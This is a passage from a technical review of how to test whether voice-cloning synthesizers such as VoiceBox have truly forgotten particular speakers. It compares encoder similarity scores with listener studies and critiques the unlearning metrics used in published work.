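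The systems ranged from complete failures to near-perfect conversions, which makes a high correlation more likely. The eight systems that listeners rated level with genuine speech had EERs from 37% to 52%, so the encoder distinguished between systems that listeners did not. Das and colleagues did not test single sentences. In the codec study by Huang and colleagues, agreement was much weaker at that level.

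A ranking can also be good even when the scores have generally dropped. Of the 26 teams that entered both tasks, 24 had a lower average cosine in the second, and the median drop was about 0.05. The language probably caused some of the drop, but the target speakers were also different and some teams changed their systems.

Later work showed that scores and listeners' ratings can stop agreeing when developers train a system to raise the score. In *Building Bilingual and Code-Switched Voice Conversion with Limited Training Data*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) penalised their Mandarin-English converter when an encoder's embedding of the output differed from the target's. The cosine similarity rose to nearly 0.7, even on a second encoder that they had not used in training, but ratings from 12 listeners hardly changed. An erasure method trained to lower an encoder's score could likewise lower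 it a lot while the voice still sounds the same.

Other researchers have trained networks to predict the listeners' ratings directly. *SVSNet+* (2024) tests one on 6,090 rated pairs from the 2020 challenge, including pairs from the cross-language task.

### Accented speakers and their clones

An accent changes speech sounds within one language. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 20 speakers of standard Mandarin with 20 who had heavy regional accents. Three commercial systems, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, cloned each speaker's voice from about 20 seconds of speech. The clones spoke the same sentences as the original recordings.

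The experimenters cut the recordings into three-second windows, each starting 1.5 seconds after the last, and discarded windows that were less than 60% speech. They measured cosine distance and, because one person's recordings also differ from each other, calculated

extra distance = distance(original, clone) − distance(original, original)

| Encoder | Original to clone, standard | Original to clone, accented | Extra distance, standard | Extra distance, accented |
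|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| x-vector | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-TDNN | 0.416 | 0.493 | 0.116 | 0.111 |
| WavLM-SV | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| UniSpeech-SAT-SV | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Accented speakers were further from their clones than standard speakers were on all five encoders, and the difference was statistically significant on three. Subtracting each speaker's own variation removed the difference. On ECAPA-TDNN, genuine recordings of the same accented speaker were 0.417 apart on average, compared with 0.337 for a standard speaker. A tester who applied one fixed threshold to both groups would conclude that the accented clones were worse, although the difference came from variation in the original recordings.

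Sixty-seven Mandarin-speaking listeners, none from the accented speakers' dialect region, then rated how much each clone sounded like the original. Clones of accented speakers got lower similarity ratings for AnyVoice and MiniMax, but ratings did not differ reliably for ElevenLabs, whose clones got the lowest ratings overall. The listeners also found clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers.

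Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems weakened the accents, which made the speech clearer but less like the person. The encoders' corrected distances did not show this loss. The uncorrected distances matched the listeners' judgements, but probably not because they measured the loss, since they came from variation among the originals.

The accent may not be the only cause, because the accented recordings came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from a collection made for speech synthesis. Speaking style or recording conditions could explain the greater variation among the accented originals, and perhaps some of the lower ratings. Recording the same people in both a regional and a standard accent would separate the effect of accent from these other causes.

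### An English prompt and a Spanish sentence

Suppose Anna is a forget speaker. A tester gives the altered synthesizer her English prompt, asks for Spanish, and gets a similarity score of 0.30. Before the erasure, her English clones scored 0.65. The fall of 0.35 combines the effect of changing the language with the effect of the erasure. The table gives invented scores for the comparisons that would separate the two.

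| Output | Reference | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's clone in English | Anna's English prompt | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Anna's clone in Spanish | Anna's English prompt | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Retained speakers' clones in Spanish | Their own English prompts | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Other people's clones in Spanish | Anna's English prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The original synthesizer already scored 0.48 in Spanish, so 0.17 of the 0.35 fall is unrelated to the erasure, which leaves 0.18. Retained speakers also lost 0.08 in Spanish, which suggests that the erasure damaged Spanish cloning in general. Only the remaining 0.10 or so is specific to Anna.

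The bottom row gives the floor for this pair of languages. Anna's Spanish clone still scores 0.20 above it, down from 0.38 before the erasure, so about half the resemblance remains. Her English clone now scores only slightly above the floor. A test in English alone would not have shown that the erasure works much less well in Spanish.

If Anna speaks Spanish, the tester should also record her speaking it. The similarity score between that recording and her English prompt is the ceiling for comparisons across the two languages. If it is 0.50, the original clone, at 0.48, was almost as close to the prompt as a genuine recording. If it is 0.65, the synthesizer had lost some of her voice in Spanish before the erasure. Using the Spanish recording as the reference for her Spanish clones, both before and after the erasure, removes the language mismatch.

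If Anna speaks only English, genuine recordings of English-Spanish bilinguals can give an approximate ceiling, though it will be less certain for her because much of the shift between languages differs from person to person. The before-and-after comparison with the same prompt and the same Spanish sentences is still possible, and it matters most, because the change of language affects the scores both before and after.

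## Whether listeners still recognise the voice

A low similarity score is misleading only if people would still hear the same speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues assumed this about their filtered recordings. In the codec studies, listeners often recognised a speaker even after heavy compression. But people also make mistakes about voices, including many on unaltered recordings.

### One person heard as two

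A listener comparing two recordings can mistake one person for two, which makes a failed erasure look successful in a test. Listeners can also mistake two people for one, and a successful erasure then looks like a failure.

*Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Lavan, Burston and Garrido asked people to sort 30 clips from a popular TV show by speaker. Each clip lasted about three seconds, and the set included the natural variation in the actors' voices. Listeners who had never seen the show heard more people than were speaking.

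Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* (2026) measured both mistakes on a much larger scale. It asked 1,290 listeners whether two clips came from the same speaker, using interviews and podcasts by 100 American public figures, and collected 124,876 answers. Listeners answered "different" 31% of the time when the clips came from different recordings of one person, and nearly 10% of the time even when they came from two parts of a single recording. They answered "same" 26% of the time when the clips came from two people of the same sex, age bracket and regional or ethnic group. So listeners could answer "different" about three times in ten even if a synthesizer copied a person's voice perfectly.

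The 105 listeners in *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) were right 78% of the time and also did better on pairs of different people. Their average sensitivity was 1.68, which is equivalent to an EER of about 20%. Sensitivity here corresponds to the distance d in the bell-curve formula used earlier for noise.

### People who know the voice

Most listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment did not know the speakers, or at least could not identify them. After each pair, the listener was asked who the first speaker was and given four names to choose from. In 78% of trials the listener picked a wrong name or "I don't know", and some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

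*Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* explains that researchers have generally treated recognising a familiar voice and comparing two unfamiliar ones as separate processes. Part of the evidence comes from patients whose brain injuries affected one ability but not the other. A listener who knows a voice can compare what they hear with a memory built up over many occasions, while a listener who doesn't has only the two recordings and must guess whether any difference between them means that the speakers are different people.

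Familiarity should therefore help most when a person's voice varies a lot. *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity* found this with celebrity voices, where variation confused listeners less if they knew the celebrities. In an earlier task with vowels and laughter, listeners who knew the speakers personally did better overall, but variation hurt their performance as much as it hurt strangers'. Speech may give a familiar listener more useful information than a vowel does. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* gives a more optimistic picture of listeners in general. Their performance did not break down in either of its two experiments, and familiarity with the voice again helped with variation within one speaker.

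Whether listeners know the speaker matters for erasure because a cloned voice is often aimed at people who do. For example, a fraudster might telephone a man in his daughter's voice. A panel of strangers could miss a resemblance that would convince the family, though a relative may also notice small errors that a stranger would not.

### The same pairs for people and encoders

Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan (2020), in *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines*, gave people and an x-vector system the same pairs of recordings. The recordings were of 40 women reading sentences aloud and talking on the telephone in a quiet booth. Thirty listeners each judged 144 pairs of three-second clips, saying whether the speaker was the same and how sure they were. The experimenters converted these answers to scores from −5 to 5 and used the scores to calculate EERs. The table gives the results in per cent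 for the 24 listeners who were native English speakers.

| Clips | Listeners | x-vector system | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 7.0 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| Both conversation | 15.1 | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| One of each | 20.7 | 21.8 | 16.4 |

People did clearly better than the system when both clips had the same style, but there was no significant difference when one clip was read and the other was conversation. The change of style tripled the listeners' EER and raised the system's by only half, so by this measure it affected people more. The listeners may also have had better sound, because the experimenters reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples per second for the system and mention no such step for the listeners.

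The same group had earlier compared read speech with pet-directed speech, the exaggerated tone people use with animals. The EER was 39% for listeners and 44% for the system, so neither did much better than guessing.

Native listeners found same-speaker pairs easier than different-speaker pairs when the recordings were read sentences, the reverse of the result for the TV show. The two kinds of pair were about equally hard when speaking styles were mixed. Listeners seem to mistake one person for two mainly when that person's recordings differ, as they do in drama and in interviews from different occasions.

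Combining the listeners' and the system's scores gave better results than either alone, which suggests that people and the system make different mistakes. Some of the gain may be an artifact, because Afshan and colleagues fitted and tested the combination on the same small set of answers. *Learning from human perception to improve automatic speaker verification in style-mismatched conditions* (2022) followed up by proposing an encoder training method inspired by listeners' strategies.

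*Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reviews other comparisons from a legal point of view. With few exceptions, automatic systems beat lay listeners. The length of the recording may matter. One study found that listeners did better than an older kind of system on recordings shorter than about ten seconds, but in another, a system given five seconds had an EER of 23%, while listeners had a pooled EER of 27% after about 18 seconds.

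Listeners also differ in how readily they judge two voices to be the same. In one test with deliberately difficult pairs, some people mistook two speakers for one in 10% of cases and others in 97%. An equal error rate (EER) doesn't show this bias because it is measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

Basu and colleagues point out that these studies seldom used the poor or mismatched recordings common in criminal cases, so there is little direct evidence on whether people or encoders perform better with noise and changes of channel.

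On ordinary recordings, current encoders are far more accurate than listeners who don't know the speaker. Four of the encoders that Tang and Groh tested, including ECAPA-TDNN, had EERs between 1.5% and 1.9% on 800 pairs of real recordings, while about 28% of listeners' answers on the same pairs were wrong. The majority vote of about 40 listeners was wrong for 17% of the same-speaker pairs and 12% of the different-speaker pairs. About a quarter of the speakers also appear in the encoders' training data, which may have helped the encoders but can hardly explain a gap this large.

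So listeners are not always better than the encoder at recognising an altered voice. The encoder may still do worse than listeners when its training did not cover the alteration, such as an unusual filter, but each case needs a listening test.

An encoder's accuracy is also different from its agreement with listeners. Resemblyzer's scores best predicted the share of "same" answers, although its EER on the real pairs was 12%. Its scores explained 43% of the variation between pairs. Tang and Groh compared random halves of the listeners and estimated that only about 70% of the variation was predictable, so Resemblyzer reached 61% of the possible maximum. Its lead over the next two encoders was too small to be reliable. It is also the encoder that failed under a simple filter in the experiment by Carbonneau and colleagues, so an encoder that agrees well with listeners on ordinary recordings may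 not agree with them once the tone has changed.

### How often people accept a clone

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial ElevenLabs system. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices were artificial. For the different-speaker pairs, they matched each speaker with the person whose voice was most similar according to an encoder.

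Tang and Groh's experiment also included clones, made with another commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table shows how often listeners in each experiment answered "same".

| Pair | Barrington and colleagues, median listener | Tang and Groh, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two real recordings | 100% | 69% |
| A person and their clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two people, real recordings | 11% | 26% |

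The middle row shows that listeners accepted the ElevenLabs clones much more often, but listeners in that experiment also accepted far more of the genuine pairs. Its speakers recorded themselves answering a list of prompts, probably in one sitting, while Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts. Acceptance was 17 points lower for the ElevenLabs clones than for the genuine pairs, and 10 points lower for the Cartesia clones. The comparison is rough because one column holds medians and the other averages, but it gives no reason to think that the Cartesia clones were worse.

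Listeners also had more doubt about the ElevenLabs clones than the median suggests. About 59% of them accepted every genuine pair, but only 27% accepted every pair with a clone. In this experiment and a companion one on telling real voices from artificial ones, listeners explaining their decisions mentioned background noise 79 times. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of noise on performance and advise people to ignore it.

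Tang and Groh also blended the cloned voices of two people in different proportions. Listeners answered "same" to 24% of the blends when the reference speaker's voice made up a tenth or less, 37% when it made up about half, and 50% when it made up more than nine tenths. The rise is gradual, so if an erasure moved a voice part of the way towards someone else's, some listeners would probably still recognise it and others would not.

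For synthetic speech, an encoder score also seems to be weaker evidence that listeners will hear the same speaker. Tang and Groh used real recordings to fit a line predicting the share of "same" answers from the score, then applied it to pairs that included a clone or a blend. On all eleven models, listeners accepted high-scoring synthetic pairs less often than the line predicted. Evidence from real recordings may therefore overstate how convincing a clone is, although nearly all the synthetic speech here came from a single system. Yang and colleagues had also found a loss in clones of accented speakers that encoder scores did not reflect.

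### Clones that scored above the real person

In the VoiceBox erasure study, Kim and colleagues asked 25 people with no expertise in audio to compare recordings with the prompt and rate their similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar"). The listeners used the same equipment in a quiet room, and each session took less than ten minutes. The table gives their average ratings. The unlearned model was trained by the study's main method.

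| Recording compared with the prompt | Retained speakers | Forget speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording of the same person | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Clone from the original model | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| Output of the unlearned model | 4.67 | 1.28 |

For retained speakers, both models' clones got higher ratings than the real person, which taken literally would mean the clones were more like the person than the person was.

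A simpler explanation lies in the instructions, which told listeners to focus on the similarity of the "speaker, speaking style, acoustic conditions, background noise, etc." The prompt came from a different recording of the same speaker, so the genuine recording could differ from it in everything but the speaker, including the passage, the reading style, the distance from the microphone and the hiss. VoiceBox continues the prompt, so its clones tend to keep the style and background as well as the voice.

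Suppose a listener marks each of the four listed qualities out of five and takes the average. A genuine recording might get 5 for the speaker, 4 for the style, 3 for the acoustics and 3 for the background, an average of 3.75. A clone with an imperfect voice might get 4 for the speaker and 5 for everything else, an average of 4.75. The clone scores higher although it sounds less like the person. These marks are invented, but the experiment ranked the two in the same order.

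Tang and Groh's results make this explanation more plausible. When both clips were of the same person, their listeners answered "same" for 91% of pairs cut from a single recording but only 69% of pairs from different recordings. Sharing a recording therefore made people more likely to hear the same person, even though the question was only about identity. The encoder in the VoiceBox study, by contrast, scored clones and genuine recordings almost equally.

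The difference between 4.47 and 4.67 is probably due to chance. Kim and colleagues give margins of 0.38 and 0.26 for these averages, so the ranges overlap widely. Erasing other people's voices is also unlikely to improve a clone.

The same problem affects the result for forget speakers, but it is too small to explain that result. The unlearned model's output probably lost the prompt's background along with the voice. The genuine recordings didn't share that background either, and they still averaged 3.89, so losing it should lower the rating by about half a point from the original clone's 4.44. The unlearned model's output scored 1.28, which is 2.6 points below the genuine recordings. Poor sound is also an unlikely cause, since in a separate comparison listeners rated the unlearned model's speech for forget speakers only 0.45 points worse than the original model's, on a scale from −3 to 3.

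So most of these listeners very likely heard a different voice. The test can't show whether the output sounded as different as a random stranger's voice would, because it included no pairs of real recordings from two different people. There is also no sign that the listeners knew the forget speakers, who were audiobook readers.

### Ratings of resemblance

Most public collections of voice ratings also record how similar listeners find two voices. *VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 70,000 ratings of about 41,000 pairs of VoxCeleb recordings, collected to train networks to predict listeners' judgements. A network trained on these ratings also worked for converted voices from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, which it had not been trained on.

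Chen and colleagues later used these ratings to compare encoders with human listeners. They report that 13 listeners rated the pairs from 1 to 6, with only about two ratings per pair, so a pair's average depends heavily on who rated it. This limits how well any encoder can match the ratings, and noise in the ratings may explain part of the weak agreement that Chen and colleagues found. This noise doesn't explain why encoders trained with some methods matched listeners better than others, because all the encoders were compared with the same ratings.

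The ratings that Kishi and colleagues used compare pairs of speakers of the same sex, with a score for each pair. They cover 100 speakers in a Japanese collection and 52 women in an English one. These ratings can show which of two other speakers sounds more like Anna, but not whether people would recognise Anna herself in two very different recordings.

### Asking whether it is the same person

For tests of erasure, a better question is whether the two recordings are of the same person. The instructions should tell listeners to ignore sound quality, background noise and speaking style, as the organisers of the 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge told theirs to ignore language. *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) used a four-point scale with no neutral middle, to make listeners decide. Such a scale also records how sure they are, so the tester can calculate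 an equal error rate (EER), as Afshan and colleagues did.

Listeners should compare the output with a second genuine recording of the forget speaker rather than with the prompt, because the output may share the prompt's background.

The test also needs real pairs, some from one person and some from two. The 2020 challenge had both. As *SVSNet+* describes, its ratings include pairs of genuine recordings of the target as an upper bound and pairs of the source and target speakers as a lower one. With these, the tester can work out how much of the voice's recognisability is left:

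share left = (P − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

P, the ceiling and the floor are now all shares of "same" answers instead of encoder scores, with P measured on the synthesizer's output. For ordinary clones in Tang and Groh's experiment, the share left is (0.59 − 0.26) / (0.69 − 0.26), or 77%. If an erasure lowered the 59% to 35%, the share left would be 21%.

That figure is fair only if the real recordings have the same faults as the output. Suppose the erasure also muffled the speech, so the tester muffles the real recordings to the same degree and plays those too. If listeners then accept 40% of the same-speaker pairs and the floor stays at 26%, the share left is (0.35 − 0.26) / (0.40 − 0.26), or 64%, which means most of the apparent erasure was due to muffling. The tester also needs to measure the floor again, because muffling may make different speakers sound more alike. The real recordings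 should also match the output in length and noise, and the tester can pass them through the synthesizer's codec or vocoder.

The same people should judge every kind of pair. Tang and Groh found that some listeners answer "same" more readily than others, and that this habit is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between two halves of a person's trials. If one group judged the clones and another the real pairs, a difference in habits could look like an effect of the erasure. The listeners should also be fluent in the language of the recordings. Afshan and colleagues found that their six non-native listeners had an equal error rate of 12% on read speech, compared with 7% for native listeners.

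Detecting a small difference takes many answers. A tester would need about 1,000 answers for each kind of pair to distinguish 30% "same" answers from a floor of 26%, and more in practice, because answers from one listener or about one speaker are not independent. A panel of 25 people can detect a collapse like the one in the VoiceBox study but could easily miss a weak resemblance that survives the erasure.

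A panel of strangers also can't show what the forget speaker's family would hear. The tester could recruit people who know the speaker, with the speaker's consent, or teach listeners the voice beforehand, as Catellier and Voran did with six voices. The tester can then ask these listeners directly whose voice they hear. The test should mix other people's voices in with the output, because a listener who expects to hear the forget speaker may mistake a stranger's voice for that speaker's.

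## Unlearning ten speakers in VoiceBox

Kim and colleagues describe their study as the first attempt to make a voice-cloning synthesizer forget particular people. It produced the VoiceBox output that listeners rated 1.28 out of 5 for similarity. The study compared six methods. Two lowered the similarity score to almost the same level, but one produced clear speech in another voice and the other produced badly broken speech.

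### Ten readers out of seven thousand

The experimenters trained their own copy of VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 readers. They chose the ten forget speakers at random from readers with a moderate amount of audio. The ten averaged about 20 minutes each, and the experimenters used about five of those minutes for testing and the rest for unlearning. For each test sentence, they cut a three-second prompt from a different recording of the same speaker.

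The retained speakers in the tests came from LibriSpeech, and none of them appear in LibriHeavy. Their scores therefore show whether the model can still clone speakers it was not trained on.

Researchers in other areas of machine learning treat deleting the data and retraining from scratch as the gold standard for unlearning. Doing this with the ten speakers' recordings lowered their average similarity score only from 0.708 to 0.687, so having the recordings in the training data had added only about 0.02. The effect was small because VoiceBox gets the voice from the prompt, which retraining doesn't remove.

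### A random voice as the target

An erasure method must give the model something to do instead of copying the voice. Kim and colleagues warn against a fixed change, such as a shift in pitch. If the model always raised Anna's pitch by a quarter, from 200 Hz to 250 Hz, a user could lower the output's pitch by a fifth and get her voice back. This method would probably still lower the similarity score, because speaker embeddings contain a good deal of information about pitch.

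The researchers wanted the model to use a different voice each time, unrelated to the prompt. Training it to do so would require recordings that nobody has, of random people speaking the forget speaker's sentences with exactly the same timing. The timing must match because VoiceBox learns from text aligned with the audio moment by moment.

The simpler method, sample-guided unlearning, joins a forget speaker's recording to a retained speaker's, hides the retained speaker's recording and trains the model to fill it in. This leaves audio on only one side of the gap, whereas VoiceBox normally learns from audio on both sides.

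Their main method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses VoiceBox to make the missing recordings:

1. Take a recording of Anna, a forget speaker, and its text.
2. Give the original model the text without a prompt, so that it speaks in a random voice.
3. Give a copy of the model the same text, with part of Anna's recording as the surrounding audio, and train the copy to produce the speech from step 2.
4. Train the copy in the ordinary way on retained speakers, so that it still imitates them.

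VoiceBox learns to move from noise towards a target spectrogram. Leaving out a very small constant, each training example has the form

point = (1 − t) × noise + t × target

direction = target − noise

where t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives the point and has to predict the direction. Suppose one entry of the spectrogram is −1 in the noise, 5 in Anna's own recording and 3 in the random voice. A quarter of the way along, ordinary training would give the network 0.5 and expect the answer 6. Unlearning gives it 0 and expects 4, with Anna's voice still on either side of the gap.

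VoiceBox can learn the whole range of these random voices, because different starting noise can lead to different voices. A network with only one possible output per prompt would learn a blurred average of them all.

The total loss gives a weight of 0.8 to the forget speakers and 0.2 to the retained ones, although forget speakers supply only about a fifth of the recordings. Training took 145,000 steps, and the forget speakers' similarity scores fell within the first tenth. The retained speakers' scores also fell early, then recovered over the rest of training.

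Some of a forget speaker's rhythm may survive unlearning. Le and colleagues designed VoiceBox with a separate network that sets how long each sound lasts, partly from the timing of the surrounding speech, and the unlearning losses apply only to the audio network. However, three seconds of speech can't carry much of a person's rhythm.

### Methods that only push away

Kim and colleagues also tried two methods from other fields that have no replacement voice. The negative-gradient method trains on the forget speakers' recordings but reverses every update, so the model's predictions for them get worse. The other method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the new model's output with the original's:

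loss = ½ × KL(retained speakers) − ½ × KL(forget speakers)

Training lowers this loss by keeping the retained speakers' output close to the original and moving the forget speakers' output away from it. The divergence has no upper limit, so moving further away always lowers the loss. If another person spoke Anna's sentence, the words would be the same and the vowels roughly similar. Noise is further from the original than that, so the loss does not steer the model towards a clear new voice.

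The table gives similarity scores and word error rates (in per cent) for all the methods.

| Model | Forget, similarity | Forget, word errors | Retained, similarity | Retained, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 2.2 | 0.643 | 2.3 |
| Further training without the ten | 0.675 | 2.3 | 0.658 | 2.2 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 5.0 | 0.437 | 6.1 |
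| KL divergence | 0.179 | 47.2 | 0.408 | 5.2 |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 2.5 | 0.523 | 2.6 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 2.4 | 0.631 | 2.5 |

The negative gradient damaged everyone's speech, so much of its fall to 0.402 has nothing to do with the ten forget speakers.

### The same score for noise and for a new voice

The KL and teacher-guided models differ by only 0.010 in similarity, and both scores are close to this encoder's scores for two different people. The KL model's word error rate is 47.2%, while the teacher-guided model's is 2.4%. Genuine recordings of the forget speakers have a rate of 2.5%, so the teacher-guided speech is as easy to transcribe as those recordings.

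Kim and colleagues describe the KL output as noise, but a recogniser still got roughly half the words right. The average similarity score rules out an even mixture of intact clones and pure noise, because if half the clips had still scored about 0.7, the other half would have needed to average about −0.35. So the KL model probably also produced a lot of half-intelligible speech that scored like a stranger's. *Demo Overview*, the study's page of audio samples, has the KL and teacher-guided outputs side by side for four forget speakers.

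Another experiment in the study shows that damage alone can produce such a score. To test whether VoiceBox could repair recordings, the experimenters added noise to half of each clip, at ten times the power of the speech.

| Audio | Similarity | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean real recordings | 0.689 | 4.3 |
| The same recordings with noise | 0.213 | 47.9 |
| KL model, forget speakers | 0.179 | 47.2 |

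The noisy clips contain the right person's real voice. They lasted four to ten seconds, so at least two seconds of each stayed clean, which would probably be enough for someone who knew the speaker to recognise the voice. Yet the noise alone lowered the similarity score by 0.476, almost as much as the KL method did. The comparison is across different speakers and tasks, but it still shows that a score of 0.179 is not evidence of a changed voice when half the words are wrong.

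A comparison with added noise also supports the teacher-guided result. Noise strong enough to lower the similarity score to about 0.2 made half the words unrecognisable, which did not happen to the teacher-guided speech. The word error rate can't rule out every kind of damage, because a filter could in principle lower the score and leave the words clear. But most listeners also heard a different voice in the teacher-guided speech.

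The StyleTTS2 method that scored lower than a stranger's voice failed in a similar way. The method, by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, explicitly penalises resemblance to a forget speaker. When they used it on a speaker from outside the training data, word errors rose from 2.70% to 9.15%, and estimated naturalness fell from 4.35 to 2.29 out of 5. They suspect that the penalty pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, so the decoder receives an input it can't handle.

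### How much of the voice is left at 0.169?

The teacher-guided score of 0.169 is slightly above the average of 0.09 for two strangers. This could mean that a trace of the voice remains, though the study's other experiments suggest a different explanation.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten speakers | 0.708 | 0.169 |
| One speaker from outside the training data | 0.678 | 0.186 |
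| Ten speakers, model trained on LibriTTS | 0.503 | 0.184 |

The voices that the original model copied least well did not end with the lowest scores, as they should have if unlearning left a fixed share of the resemblance. Similarity also ended at 0.164 when the model unlearned only one of the ten speakers, and at 0.159 when it unlearned three. A score of about 0.17 may therefore be what this encoder gives VoiceBox speech in an unrelated voice. Kim and colleagues could have settled this by scoring the original model's promptless speech, which they had already generated for their randomness measure, against the forget speakers' prompts.

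The score also depends on a setting called guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the text and prompt:

direction used = (1 + α) × (direction with text and prompt) − α × (direction with neither)

The main results use α = 0.7. At α = 0, the forget speakers' score rose from 0.169 to 0.265, a change almost ten times the difference between the teacher-guided and KL models. Kim and colleagues think the model relies more on the prompt at that setting. But more reliance on the prompt should also have raised the retained speakers' score, which fell from 0.631 to 0.552. Anyone who runs the model can change α, so an erasure test should cover several values.

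Kim and colleagues then tried to restore the voices by retraining the unlearned model on the forget speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, the similarity score rose to 0.735, but with one minute it stayed at 0.162. The 15-minute training also lowered the retained speakers' score to 0.303, so they see it as building a new synthesizer for the ten people rather than recovering the old one. That seems reasonable, since 15 minutes of someone's speech is enough to train other synthesizers too. The result also helps check the test, because it shows that the same kind of model and encoder could still give the forget speakers a high score.

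Teacher-guided unlearning had little effect on the cloning of similar voices. For retained prompts that scored above 0.40 against some forget speaker's recording, the teacher-guided model's clones had a similarity score of 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model and 0.316 for the KL model. This precision is good for the retained speakers, but disguised prompts might exploit it. A user could shift the pitch of Anna's recording so that the model processes it as someone else's voice, then shift the output back. Kim and colleagues report no test of this.

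### A measure of randomness

Because they wanted an unpredictable voice, Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting, or spk-ZRF. For every test sentence, they generate speech from the model under test with a prompt, and speech from the original model without one. The encoder turns both into embeddings, and a function called softmax converts each embedding s into positive numbers that add up to 1:

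pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

They treat the results, P and Q, as probability distributions and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when the two are identical:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD over all sentences

They take a value near 1 to mean that the voice is nearly as random as the original model's speech without a prompt, and a value near 0 to mean that it follows a predictable pattern. A higher value is better for forget speakers, while the value for retained speakers should match the original model's.

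| Model | Forget speakers | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Further training without the ten | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| Negative gradient | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| KL divergence | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Sample-guided | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.871 | 0.857 |

In this experiment, spk-ZRF separates the two models that the similarity score could not. The KL model has the lowest value for forget speakers and the teacher-guided model has the highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the KL model responds to forget speakers in a consistent, overfitted way.

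The broken audio is a simpler explanation. The spk-ZRF measure compares each output with clean promptless speech, and noise would move the output's embedding away from that speech whether or not the voice was predictable. The measure uses the same encoder as the similarity score, so it has the same confounds. Its one advantage is that noise makes an erasure look worse by spk-ZRF but better by similarity, so low values of both are a warning sign. The word error rate shows the problem much more clearly.

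spk-ZRF measures how close a model's outputs are, on average, to the voices of the original model without a prompt, so it doesn't really capture randomness either. Suppose the promptless model uses voice A half the time and voice B the other half, and the divergence between A and B is d. A model that also picks A or B at random will match the reference half the time, for an average divergence of d/2. So will a model that always uses voice A. A model that always used a distribution halfway between A and B would do at least as well as either of these models. A completely fixed voice can therefore score as high as a random one, even though spk-ZRF is supposed to expose fixed voices.

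The softmax is a further problem. It makes sense when each entry stands for a category, such as "cat" or "dog" in an image classifier, but the entries of a speaker embedding do not stand for possible speakers or any other categories. With two entries and logarithms to base 2, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a value of 0.84. Doubling both embeddings lowers it to 0.53, and rotating the original pair by 45 degrees raises it to 0.92, although the angle between them stays at 90 degrees and their cosine similarity stays at 0.

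Kim and colleagues evidently did not scale the embeddings to length 1 before the softmax, because with a few hundred entries per embedding, that would have put every spk-ZRF value above 0.99. The length of an embedding therefore affects spk-ZRF, and that length may well vary with noise or clip duration.

The differences are also small. Teacher-guided unlearning raised the value for forget speakers by 0.025. Retraining from scratch lowered the value for retained speakers by 0.034, although it hardly changed how well the model cloned them. Values from different systems are also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues reported 0.925 for F5-TTS without erasure, which is higher than the value for VoiceBox after unlearning.

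A more direct test of randomness would be to give the model the same prompt from Anna many times and score the outputs against each other. A fixed voice would give scores near the same-speaker ceiling, while random voices should score about as low as the original model's promptless outputs scored against each other. The study comes close to this with a two-dimensional map of the embeddings for eight forget speakers, on which the teacher-guided outputs are mixed together whichever speaker supplied the prompt. Such a map distorts distances, but it is better evidence of unpredictable voices than a rise from 0.846 to 0.871.

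The tester can also easily check for a reversible pitch change by shifting the pitch of each output up and down in small steps and recording its highest similarity to the forget speaker. Strangers' recordings need the same treatment, because the highest of many scores will be higher than a single score even when the voice is unrelated.

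## Suppressing voices in F5-TTS and StyleTTS2

On VoiceBox, the best method gave the forget speakers a clear new voice. Two studies from 2026 tried other synthesizers, and their similarity scores are harder to interpret. TruS, which Lee and colleagues built for F5-TTS, lowered the score only part of the way towards a stranger's. In StyleTTS2, Lertpetchpun and colleagues' strongest method lowered it past that point but also damaged the speech.

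### Steering away from one voice

F5-TTS turns noise into speech in steps, as VoiceBox does. At each step, the data pass through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation. TruS edits some of these activations.

Lee and colleagues first average the activations from 30 retained speakers, with one recording each, separately for every layer and step. The average, P, represents an ordinary voice at that point in the network. For a forget speaker with activation X, TruS takes the difference from the average and scales it to length 1:

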